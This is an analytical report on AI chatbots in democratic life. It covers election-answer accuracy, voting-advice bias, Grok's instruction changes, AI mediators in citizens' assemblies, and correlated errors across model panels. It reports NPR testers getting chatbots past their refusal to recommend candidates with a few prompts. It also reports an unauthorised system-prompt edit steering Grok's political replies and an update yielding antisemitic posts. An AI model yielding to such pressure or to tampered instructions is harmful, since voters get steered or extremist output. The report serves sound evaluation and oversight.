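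States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports much higher accuracy. In autumn 2025 its researchers found verifiable errors in 6.9 per cent of Google's AI search summaries and 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's responses. In January and February 2026 they found none in 402 responses. The later round covered more kinds of question but only three states, and most of its questions concerned statewide rules. Gardner's researchers tested more products, much closer to the election, and counted outdated answers as failures.

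A chatbot's answer can be free of errors and still leave out a candidate, which is as hard to notice as a missing theme in a consultation summary. ChatGPT omitted declared candidates in 88.9 per cent of its responses when States United asked it who was running for governor. Much of this came from Arizona, where filing was still open and at least nine people had declared.

For The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48 per cent of the time and, when they did name one, were wrong 22 per cent of the time, according to Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*. Only about 41 per cent of guides therefore gave the right district. ChatGPT invented a Missouri Senate race, and Claude listed local politicians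 in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

Many of these errors came from websites that seemed to be written with AI. Asking another chatbot may not catch a mistake, since both may have used the same bad page.

Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on various news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. A more useful figure, though still a high one, is that nearly 36 per cent contained at least one factual error.

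Accuracy has probably improved since the previous national election. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, from Proof News, reports a 2024 test in which most of the expert testers judged about half of the answers inaccurate. The tests used different questions and standards, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Refusals that give way

The main chatbots are designed not to tell people how to vote. NPR tested five of them on New York races, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was in a hurry, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Meta AI gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. None gave a list to the independent, and Gemini refused all three personas, according to Bot Mutiny.

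The test was small and NPR pushed for the result, as OpenAI complained. Anthropic said that Claude's lists were based on criteria the user had supplied, and that users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01 per cent of US conversations during one week in September. Anthropic's distinction is reasonable, because a voter who asks which candidates oppose new gun laws wants a fact, even if the answer decides their vote. But the lists depend on which of a candidate's statements the model finds and how it weighs them.

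A chatbot's advice may also follow the user's lead too closely. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces a person's existing leanings, leaving them more confident without having learned much. If so, that voter would find it hard to recognise a wrong answer. During the 2024 campaign, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put 12,000 questions about the election to a dozen models almost daily, collected more than 16 million responses and found the answers sensitive to steering, according to Fortune (2025). Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III lead a project on the effects of voters' use of AI. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the project's researchers were still working out how to analyse their data and thought it too early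 for firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy.

### The Dutch test of voting advice

The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting recommendations more systematically before the general election of 29 October 2025. It compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established voting-advice websites, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). The news aggregator Particle News reports in *Dutch regulator warns voters off AI chatbots* that the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, and that the inputs were simulated voters whose views matched the positions of Dutch parties. Unlike real voters, these profiles have a correct answer, because one built from the positions of the Christian Democrats (CDA) should produce a recommendation for the CDA.

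The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 per cent of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80 per cent. The PVV came first in about 30 per cent of cases and the alliance in about 25 per cent, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Several other parties, including the CDA, almost never came first.

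Whether 56 per cent is too high depends on the mix of profiles. If the profiles were spread evenly over the 15 parties then in parliament, two parties should together have come first about 13 per cent of the time. If the mix followed the opinion polls, the share should have been just over a third. The chatbots exceeded both figures. Torre News reports in *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning* that the authority also found that the CDA and some other parties hardly appeared even when the input exactly matched their positions. This finding is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the mix.

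Such a bias matters more when many voters consult the same few systems. Suppose that 10 million people vote and 5 per cent of them follow a chatbot's advice. If the chatbot raises two parties' combined share of this group from 35 to 56 per cent, those parties gain 105,000 votes, or about one and a half of the 150 seats in the Dutch lower house. If the same 500,000 people had asked friends with varied opinions, much of the bad advice would have cancelled out. The 5 per cent figure is an assumption, but a plausible one for the near future. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) cites a Dutch survey in which 17.2 per cent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9 per cent of those aged 55 and over.

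A later Danish test also found uneven recommendations, but not the same pull towards the far right and the left. Researchers built fictitious voters from candidates' answers to a public questionnaire. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, Liberal Alliance and the centrist Moderates disproportionately often, and some models never gave first place to the Conservatives or Venstre, two long-established parties. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on the country, the models and how researchers ask, which makes it hard for voters to correct for.

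StemWijzer, by contrast, shows every voter the same policy statements, asks whether they agree, and compares their answers with the parties' positions. If a voter and a party agree on 21 of 30 statements, the match is 70 per cent before any extra weight for issues the voter considers important. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and a party that finds its position misstated can complain before the election.

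Many voters also share the same voting-advice website, and its makers influence the advice by choosing the statements. If they leave out housing, every user gets advice that ignores it, but critics can read the list and notice the omission. A chatbot has no fixed list, and even its developer can't see its scoring. The Dutch authority's deputy head, Monique Verdier, called the way chatbots work "unclear and difficult to verify", according to The Jakarta Post's *Don’t ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025).

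A chatbot could still explain the statements on a voting-advice website while the published method does the matching. Velez similarly suggests that election tools in the United States use a verified database of candidates' positions instead of whatever is on the internet.

### Grok and changes to its instructions

Grok, a chatbot built by xAI and now owned by SpaceX, is part of the social network X. Users can tag it under a post to ask whether the post is true, and Grok replies in public, so everyone who reads the thread may see the answer. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok was the worst of the four chatbots in Forum AI's study for factual errors about elections.

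In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised stricter review of such edits and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing the prompt.

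In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI apologised and said the cause was an update to the software around the bot, not the underlying language model. The update, which was live for less than a day, added instructions for Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people, so its replies to extremist posts could be extremist too.

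Ordinary errors come from gaps in what a model has learned or found. They vary from question to question, and a good sample of questions can estimate how common they are. A changed instruction can alter every answer on a subject at once, in a direction somebody chose, while the model works as designed. Earlier test results are then no longer a reliable guide to its answers on that subject. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 1,000 test questions wrong, and a new instruction then makes all its answers on one political topic false. If five of the questions cover that topic, repeating the test would show the error rate rising from 2 per cent to at most 2.5 per cent, which looks like random variation.

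This is a failure of control, so better training data would not prevent it. Prevention depends on who can change the instructions, who must approve the change and how quickly outsiders can see it. xAI said an employee got round the rules in the May episode. The July episode was a worse failure of control, because the company released the update itself and did not foresee the effect.

Companies also change how their systems answer election questions as part of ordinary maintenance. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions to improve how it responds to requests for voting advice. Around 2 February 2026, midway through States United's study, Google's search engine began answering many election questions with a bare list of links instead of a written summary. Responses had averaged about 225 words, and many now contained nine. The summaries had mentioned a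 state's official election site 55.6 per cent of the time. The lists never mentioned one in words, but they still contained on average more than one link to a state government page.

States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and the reasons in its answer included making search more profitable. A model's account of its owner's motives is weak evidence, and Google may have meant the change as a safeguard against errors. Either way, one company changed how a large part of the electorate received election information during a campaign year, and voters had no say in it.

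### Chatbots compared with the alternatives

A fair test compares chatbots with what voters would otherwise use. Velez points out that few people will spend hours at the county clerk's office, and he thinks the case for an ordinary internet search is weaker than it was a year ago. A Californian who used Claude to help him choose among 61 candidates for governor called his vote the most informed he had ever cast. Without Claude, he might have relied on name recognition. That doesn't prove he was well informed, but he did compare candidates he might otherwise have ignored.

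Chatbots also do fairly well against some kinds of falsehood. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found they debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if that share of a class got the answers right with a traditional search engine. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion, added that search tools were never neutral either.

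A success rate of three in four is worse in a chatbot that answers millions of people than in a student. When a quarter of a class gets something wrong, classmates and the teacher can correct them, but if a chatbot fails to recognise a false story, most people who ask about it may get the same bad answer. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of Americans who get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes, though they can report only the errors they noticed.

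Before a school board election, David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and persuasion, gave an AI model the video of an hour-long candidates' forum and asked who best matched his values. He then checked his choices with friends who followed local politics. This was safer than the way most people use these tools, because the model worked from a source he had chosen and his friends could judge the result from their own knowledge. A voter without such friends would have to watch at least part of the video to check the model's answer.

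### The safeguards companies and users have tried

The simplest safeguard is to send people to a better source. When a user asks Claude about registration or polling places, a banner points to TurboVote, a service from the non-profit Democracy Works, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). ChatGPT instead includes Democracy Works data in its answers, with links to official sites, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). The advantage of a banner is that it is separate from the generated text, so it stays correct when the answer is wrong.

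Schaul and Duncan found that these partnerships did not prevent serious errors. But OpenAI's announcement that its arrangement was live came only four days before the Post published, so the newspaper had probably collected at least some of its guides before then. The partnerships also help mainly with procedure, whereas many of the errors the Post found concerned races and candidates. Because ChatGPT and Claude both refer people to Democracy Works, a wrong deadline in its database could reach users of both. Democracy Works lowers that risk by compiling its data with election officials and monitoring changes, and voters can also check the linked official sites.

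Companies also test their own models. In April Anthropic reported that two versions of Claude scored 95 and 96 per cent for even-handedness on political prompts, and it published the method so that others could repeat the test. It also found that the models searched the web for 92 and 95 per cent of questions about the midterms. But searching does not guarantee a correct answer. In Gardner's October sample, a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, though she may have tested a different version.

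Independent tests are more persuasive, but their results tend to come late. The Dutch authority issued its warning eight days before the election, and Gardner's October results came out eight days before the midterms. That is enough time to warn voters but hardly enough to repair a product and retest it. Earlier tests go out of date, as States United found when Google changed its format halfway through. Outsiders could run a short, fixed set of questions every week and after each announced change, which would be less thorough but more likely to catch a sudden shift. The set would need many questions on each contested topic, because a change like the one in May 2025 can be missed in an overall average.

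Since May 2025, xAI has published what it says are Grok's instructions, which gives outsiders another check on the chatbot because they can read the instructions and object to them. But publication did not prevent the July episode. Readers cannot confirm that Grok uses the published text or stop a bad change before it takes effect.

On X, people also check posts through Community Notes, a system that predates Grok's role as fact-checker. Volunteers write short corrections, and others rate them as helpful or not. X does not simply count the votes, since the larger political camp would then always win. Its published method predicts each rating as follows:

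rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the average rating and i(rater) is how generous a rater tends to be. The two f values place the rater and the note on a scale that the software derives from past ratings, which often resembles the political left-right spectrum. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its popularity and i(note) stays low. X shows a note when i(note) is high enough, which normally requires approval from people who usually disagree.

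Community Notes are a useful second check alongside Grok because a faulty instruction to the chatbot does not change how thousands of people rate a correction. Grok's own replies are posts, so they can receive notes too. But the same company runs both systems and could alter the rating formula as easily as the chatbot's instructions, so the two checks are not fully independent. X has also let AI programs draft notes since 2025, although people still rate them. The larger weakness of notes is that they are slow. Grok answers almost at once, while a note appears only after enough people with differing views have rated it helpful, and most proposed notes never reach that point.

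## AI mediators in citizens' assemblies and group discussion

A citizens' assembly is a group, usually drawn by lottery to resemble the wider population, that meets to hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. Governments and other organisations have run more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums, according to *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext. Assemblies are slow and expensive, and organisers are starting to use AI to save time.

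Some AI tools do clerical work, such as transcribing and translating what people say. Others organise the discussion. The platform Pol.is groups participants by how they vote on each other's short comments, which reveals comments that appeal to several groups. Stanford University's online platform gives everyone in a small group equal speaking time and prompts people who have been silent. The most ambitious tools write a statement that the whole group might accept. A well-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

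### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system mostly on groups of about five people. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
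3. Another model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as if holding an election, and keeps the most successful drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
6. Each person privately criticises the winner. The system writes and selects new drafts in the light of the criticisms, the participants rank them, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

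The rule for combining rankings has to work even when some drafts are nearly identical. Suppose three people favour a compromise and two prefer a blunter statement. If the model has written three versions of the compromise, each might get one first-choice vote, and the blunt statement would win with two. The Habermas Machine avoids this with a voting rule that keeps near-duplicates from splitting the vote. One such rule, the Schulze method, compares drafts in pairs, so the blunt statement would lose 3–2 to every version of the compromise.

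An earlier system used predicted approval scores instead of rankings. Suppose five people would score one draft 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and would all score another draft 5. A rule that maximises the average picks the first draft (5.8 against 5), while a rule that protects the least satisfied person picks the second. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, consider an explicit rule an advantage because organisers can adjust it to give minorities more weight. But whoever runs the system can also use the rule to steer the result, and participants may never see it because they vote only on the drafts that survive the simulated election.

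### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people, but only 439 of them, in 75 groups, took part in the comparison with human mediators. One member of each group acted as mediator, received some training and was promised a bonus for winning statements. The others preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The mediators were not professionals, and they had no chance to revise their statements after criticism.

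This lead is modest. If the system failed, a group of five could appoint a member as mediator and probably get a statement of similar quality, though in minutes instead of seconds.

The criticism stage helped. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People might like a statement more just because they had worked on it, so the researchers also compared revisions written with and without the criticisms. Participants still ranked those that used the criticisms higher.

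Groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares of members for and against a proposal widened by about eight percentage points on average, but did not change in groups that only read each other's opinions. A similar shift followed the human mediators' winning statements, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than AI.

The researchers then ran an online assembly with 200 people who matched the British population on age, ethnicity and other characteristics. It met for three one-hour sessions and heard no experts. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinion on Brexit did not move. Every group had the same AI mediator, so a bias in it could have pushed them all the same way. The researchers found no significant link between the side a statement favoured and the direction opinion moved. This is somewhat reassuring,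 but the test could not detect bias in which arguments the statements included.

### Whether minority views survive

The Habermas Machine treated minorities fairly on a simple measure, the weight its statements gave to their opinions. When groups disagreed, the minority made up 29 per cent of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. Even so, support grew more often for the majority position than for the minority position.

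In a group of five, though, a minority is only one or two people, so a model can hardly overlook them. The measure also records only how far a statement leans towards one side, so a statement on the voting age could fall at the right point between the two sides and still leave out the minority's main reason.

AI mediation is harder in large groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined summaries written by 18 language models. Researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Another model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. People who considered themselves a minority scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. For comparison, the best and worst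 of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in overall quality.

The researchers also used software to find unusual opinions, such as an argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race. These scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average, while opinions picked at random showed almost no gap. People who called themselves a minority often wrote hesitantly, and the software mostly identified different people. Summaries may therefore neglect both rare arguments and uncertain speakers. The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference, although Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that order can matter.

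The size of these gaps is uncertain because the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48). The study also included no human-written summaries, so it does not show that AI neglects minorities more than a human note-taker would. DeepMind's experiment did compare AI statements with human ones, and outside raters found no significant difference in whether they included the minority view.

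Some researchers propose using models to speak for people who are absent. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It compares 54 models with 526 sets of answers that people gave after real deliberations, using an index of how consistently people who agree about the reasons also agree about the policies. People averaged 0.34 and the models 0.18. The models had no special training and had not seen the discussions, so developers could probably improve the models' score.

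### The abilities that deliberation builds

Chwalisz and colleagues argue that AI tools shouldn't be judged only by the statements and summaries they produce, because assemblies also train people in seven abilities. They call these "deliberative muscles" because they weaken without use. A tool strengthens an ability if people keep the ability once the tool is gone, and replaces it if they get worse at the task when they lose the tool. For example, people who learn arithmetic on an abacus can later calculate without one.

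| Ability | AI strengthens it by | AI replaces it by |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | asking people what they value and why | inferring their views from demographic data |
| Reasoning | turning long briefings into audio or video | weighing the arguments for them |
| Dialogue | translating speakers as they talk | writing people's contributions |
| Vulnerability (sharing feelings, tolerating conflict) | pointing out objections the group has passed over | softening harsh remarks before others hear them |
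| Collaboration | drafting a summary for the group to revise | presenting a finished summary as the group's view |
| Imagination | finding earlier attempts at similar ideas | describing the future for people |
| Facilitation | reminding a new facilitator who hasn't spoken | deciding who speaks and when |

The authors class the Habermas Machine as replacing deliberation, because its participants never meet. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra adds that DeepMind measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust or respect each other. He also worries that people who think a machine is neutral will examine its statements less closely. DeepMind's researchers accept that meeting in person may build trust and empathy, but note that people who write privately face less social pressure.

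The claim that these abilities weaken without use is plausible but largely untested for deliberation. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that they had to classify many tools by reasoning rather than evidence. Most citizens will never sit in an assembly, so they have little practice to lose. The argument is stronger for facilitators, who guide discussions repeatedly and would lose that practice if AI replaced them.

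### One summary tool used in two ways

Suppose 40 people spend a day discussing housing at small tables while an AI tool transcribes them. Overnight the tool sorts their remarks into themes. The next morning, the organisers could present the result as what the assembly said, or hand it out as a draft for members to check against their memories and rewrite. One facilitator told DemocracyNext that grouping ideas into themes is "the heart of the process". Members practise working out where the group stands only if they rewrite the draft.

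An assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, had 40 members who spoke seven languages between them. At the end of the day, each member received a summary in their own language, which a facilitator had reviewed. The assembly used Dembrane, a tool whose co-founder also co-wrote the DemocracyNext paper.

Even when members can revise a draft, they may correct its sentences without noticing that an argument is missing. People who start from a draft tend to keep it, as British officials probably did with AI-suggested themes. Members would get more practice and could check the draft better if each table wrote down its own main points before seeing it. A tool can also strengthen one ability while the assembly depends on it for something else. If Dembrane had failed in Esch, members could still have discussed the issues, but the organisers would have needed interpreters at short notice.

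### Who would take part

Assemblies need people to accept the invitation, and AI may put some of them off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running a deliberation, three assigned at random to AI and three to humans, and said how interested they would be in taking part. Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, a small effect of about 0.15 standard deviations. Respondents also expected the discussion to be worse when AI was used. They were especially reluctant to let AI summarise and organise arguments, which many experts consider its most promising use, but they rated AI and human fact-checkers about the same.

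People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI were about as willing to join either kind of discussion, so the reluctance came mainly from sceptics. An assembly without them could still match the population on age, sex and education, but it would have fewer members inclined to question an AI summary. Organisers could also balance for attitudes to AI when they draw lots.

The survey described AI to people who had not used it in a deliberation. DeepMind's participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, and they often said they liked the process. But they had agreed to take part, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about people who would refuse.

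### The case for AI in large-scale deliberation

The best argument for AI is that large-scale deliberation may not happen without it. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to combine equal influence, wide participation and careful discussion. Elections involve many people but little discussion, while assemblies allow careful discussion among very few. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) reports that AI helped Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses on a disputed land-use question. Weinberg says this would previously have been impossible for a city government.

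Helping thousands of people discuss comments is a different task from analysing those comments, and DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine only on groups of up to five. Its researchers warn that searching for statements that thousands of people would endorse might produce short, bland ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among tables in groups of ten, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

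This design could be hard on small minorities. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 residents share a view and are seated at random. About 26 tables would include at least one of them, but only three or four would include more than one. If the table statements leave out lone dissenters, the view will almost disappear at the first stage.

Large exercises would also be the hardest to continue if the AI failed or its supplier withdrew it. A general chatbot might not be a good replacement for a specialised mediator. In DeepMind's tests, its small, specially trained system did better than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was given only instructions, though today's general models are far more capable.

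### Which safeguards organisers have tried

Keeping human facilitators in reserve is the least tested safeguard. Chwalisz and colleagues argue that assemblies with strong human skills can carry on when technology fails, but they don't describe any that have kept facilitators on standby or rehearsed working without AI. At one facilitator for every ten people, an assembly of 40 would need four, which is affordable, but a discussion among 1,000 people would need 100. Chwalisz and colleagues also want professional facilitators to train citizens to run their own discussions, which could provide a reserve for larger events.

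Organisers and researchers have more experience letting participants approve summaries. Participants rank and criticise the Habermas Machine's summaries, and those using Dembrane can challenge its analysis while they are still in the room, according to Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026). This works best in small groups, where people remember what others said. In a large exercise, most people can check only their own contribution, so Weinberg proposes showing them how the system classified it and letting them report mistakes. A majority vote also protects minorities poorly, because three people in a group of five can approve a statement that misrepresents the other two.

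Enríquez and colleagues recommend offering several options instead of one, to reduce anchoring. DeepMind's participants ranked several drafts, but one model wrote them all and the developers ruled out only exact duplicates, so every draft could omit the same argument. The comparison with human mediators suggests a better method: let the group choose between an AI draft and one written by a person who hasn't seen it. The human draft would be less likely to repeat the model's omissions, and writing it would keep facilitators in practice.

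Open-source platforms are already in use. Outsiders can inspect the code of Pol.is, and communities can adapt Decidim and deliberation.io to their needs. But an open platform may still send its text to a company's closed model, and it would lose its AI features if the company withdrew access. Chwalisz and colleagues favour public models such as Spain's ALIA, but accept that these may be expensive and less capable at first.

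Researchers have measured how well AI preserves minority views, but mandatory checks are still a proposal. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether a tool preserves rare and dissenting views as well as human summarisers do, and would keep tools that fail out of public deliberations. An assembly could run a rougher check itself. Before anyone opens the AI's summary, each facilitator would write down an argument that only one or two people at the table made, then see whether the summary includes it.

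## Do several AI models make the same mistakes?

People who distrust a single AI model often suggest asking several and taking the majority view. A voter can ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question, and the Department for Transport's consultation tool already assigns themes by majority vote among several models. Voting corrects a mistake that only one model makes, but the result is still wrong when most of them make the same mistake, so the method's value depends on how often that happens.

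### Condorcet's theorem and the shared adviser

The usual argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) sets out the theorem's assumptions. A group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Every member has the same chance of being right, that chance is better than half, and nobody's vote depends on anyone else's. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches certainty.

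For n members who are each right with probability p, the probability of a correct majority is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from n. Suppose 101 citizens each have a 60 per cent chance of being right. On average about 61 of them will be right, and the majority needs only 51, so it is correct about 98 per cent of the time.

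Now suppose 40 of them copy one adviser, who is right 90 per cent of the time. Each follower's accuracy rises from 60 to 90 per cent, and the average across all citizens rises to 72 per cent. But whenever the adviser is wrong, all 40 followers vote the wrong way, and the correct side needs 51 of the other 61 votes, which almost never happens. The majority is therefore right only as often as the adviser, and the risk of a wrong decision rises from 2 to 10 per cent, even though every follower made a sensible choice.

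If the adviser is right 99 per cent of the time, the majority is too, up from 98 per cent without the adviser. Heavy reliance on one adviser harms the group only when the adviser is less reliable than the majority would have been alone.

The number of followers also matters. If only ten people copy the 90 per cent adviser, the majority is still right about 98 per cent of the time, and with 20 it is right about 93 per cent. Karge shows that, however bad the adviser, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows if each member's chance of following the adviser is below d/(1 + d). Here d is a member's chance of being right when deciding alone, minus the chance of being wrong. For members who are right 60 per cent of the time, d is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, so the limit is one in six. For members who are right 80 per cent of the time, the limit is three in eight.

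The example makes a world without AI look better than it is. Real citizens read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so their errors were never independent. If the public already shared a false belief, a good chatbot could help correct it.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

The same reasoning applies when the voters are AI models. Researchers measure the dependence between two models' errors by their correlation, r. It is 0 if knowing where one model fails is no help in predicting where the other does, and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together. A panel of n models with an average correlation of r contains about this many independent opinions:

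effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey statistics. If n models are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them reduces the variance of the error to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of one model's. Averaging m independent models would reduce it to 1/m, so the n models are equivalent to m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent models. A sixth would add only 0.03, and no number of models could raise the total above 1/r, which is about 1.7.

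The formula also applies to citizens. Karge shows that if each citizen follows the same adviser with probability π, and the adviser is as competent as they are, any two votes have a correlation of π². When that probability is 40 per cent, the correlation is 0.16, so 101 citizens count as about six independent voters.

Asking different models is at least better than asking one model repeatedly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of unfamiliar quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model would therefore count as 1.1 independent opinions, and thirty from different models as 1.65.

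### Tests with known answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, covering more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

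The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although there was no publicly known link between them. A buyer who chooses models from two companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

However, random choice is a weak baseline. Examiners write wrong options to be tempting, so two strangers' wrong answers would also match more than a third of the time. The result shows that the models' errors overlap, but not how much of the overlap is specific to AI.

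Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested majority voting. They gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

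The researchers' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. Their panel of 15 models averaged about 75 per cent and included some weak ones, two of them below 60 per cent. The vote beat that average by almost ten points and beat 11 of the models, so it would have helped a user who didn't know which model was best. It still fell well short of the roughly 98 per cent it would have reached if the models' errors had been independent.

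They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, and infer that the panel collectively knew the answers. But if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. The test also caused some of the shared failures, since a few questions were about a document the models had not received or a court ruling made after their training.

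*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine AI models from seven companies on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member 71.8 per cent, whereas a simulation of independent models with the same error rates reached 94 per cent. Weak members cannot explain this result, because all nine models were about equally good. On two other datasets, the panel fell 14 and 8 points short of the score expected from independent models.

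On the same material, panels of people counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent opinions. This comparison favours people because a human majority set the answer key. Kohli also simulated the human panels by drawing ten random answers for each item, instead of following the same ten people throughout. People are probably more varied than models, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Models' errors also overlap when they judge longer texts. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models marked too high, or all three too low, on 63 per cent of assignments, when independent errors would have produced an expected 19 per cent. The models also pulled marks towards the middle, so a ten-point difference between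 two assignments shrank to about three points. Averaging the models' marks could not remove their shared bias.

Averaging did about as well as the best model at each university. Because the best model varied between universities, Corsi and colleagues describe averaging as insurance against choosing the wrong one. A weakness of their error measure is that each assignment had only one official human mark. Earlier studies found correlations between human markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93, so when three models disagree with one lecturer, the lecturer may be wrong.

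### Forecasts, and whether shared bias reaches people

A model may have seen the answers to exam questions in training, so forecasts are a harder test, provided the event came after the training data ended. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The events were already over and the models had probably seen some of the outcomes, but removing the questions where this was suspected hardly changed the results. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, so by the formula above the three count as about 1.2 independent models, though Spiro puts the number at 1.3.

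This correlation overstates how far the models share a fault. Suppose two forecasters both correctly give each of a series of coin tosses a 50 per cent chance of heads. Both are off by half on every toss, always in the same direction, so their errors have a correlation of 1 even though neither has made a mistake. Human forecasters face the same unavoidable uncertainty, yet Spiro cites typical correlations between them of only 0.1 to 0.3. That suggests chance alone doesn't explain the models' shared errors, although the human figures come from other research.

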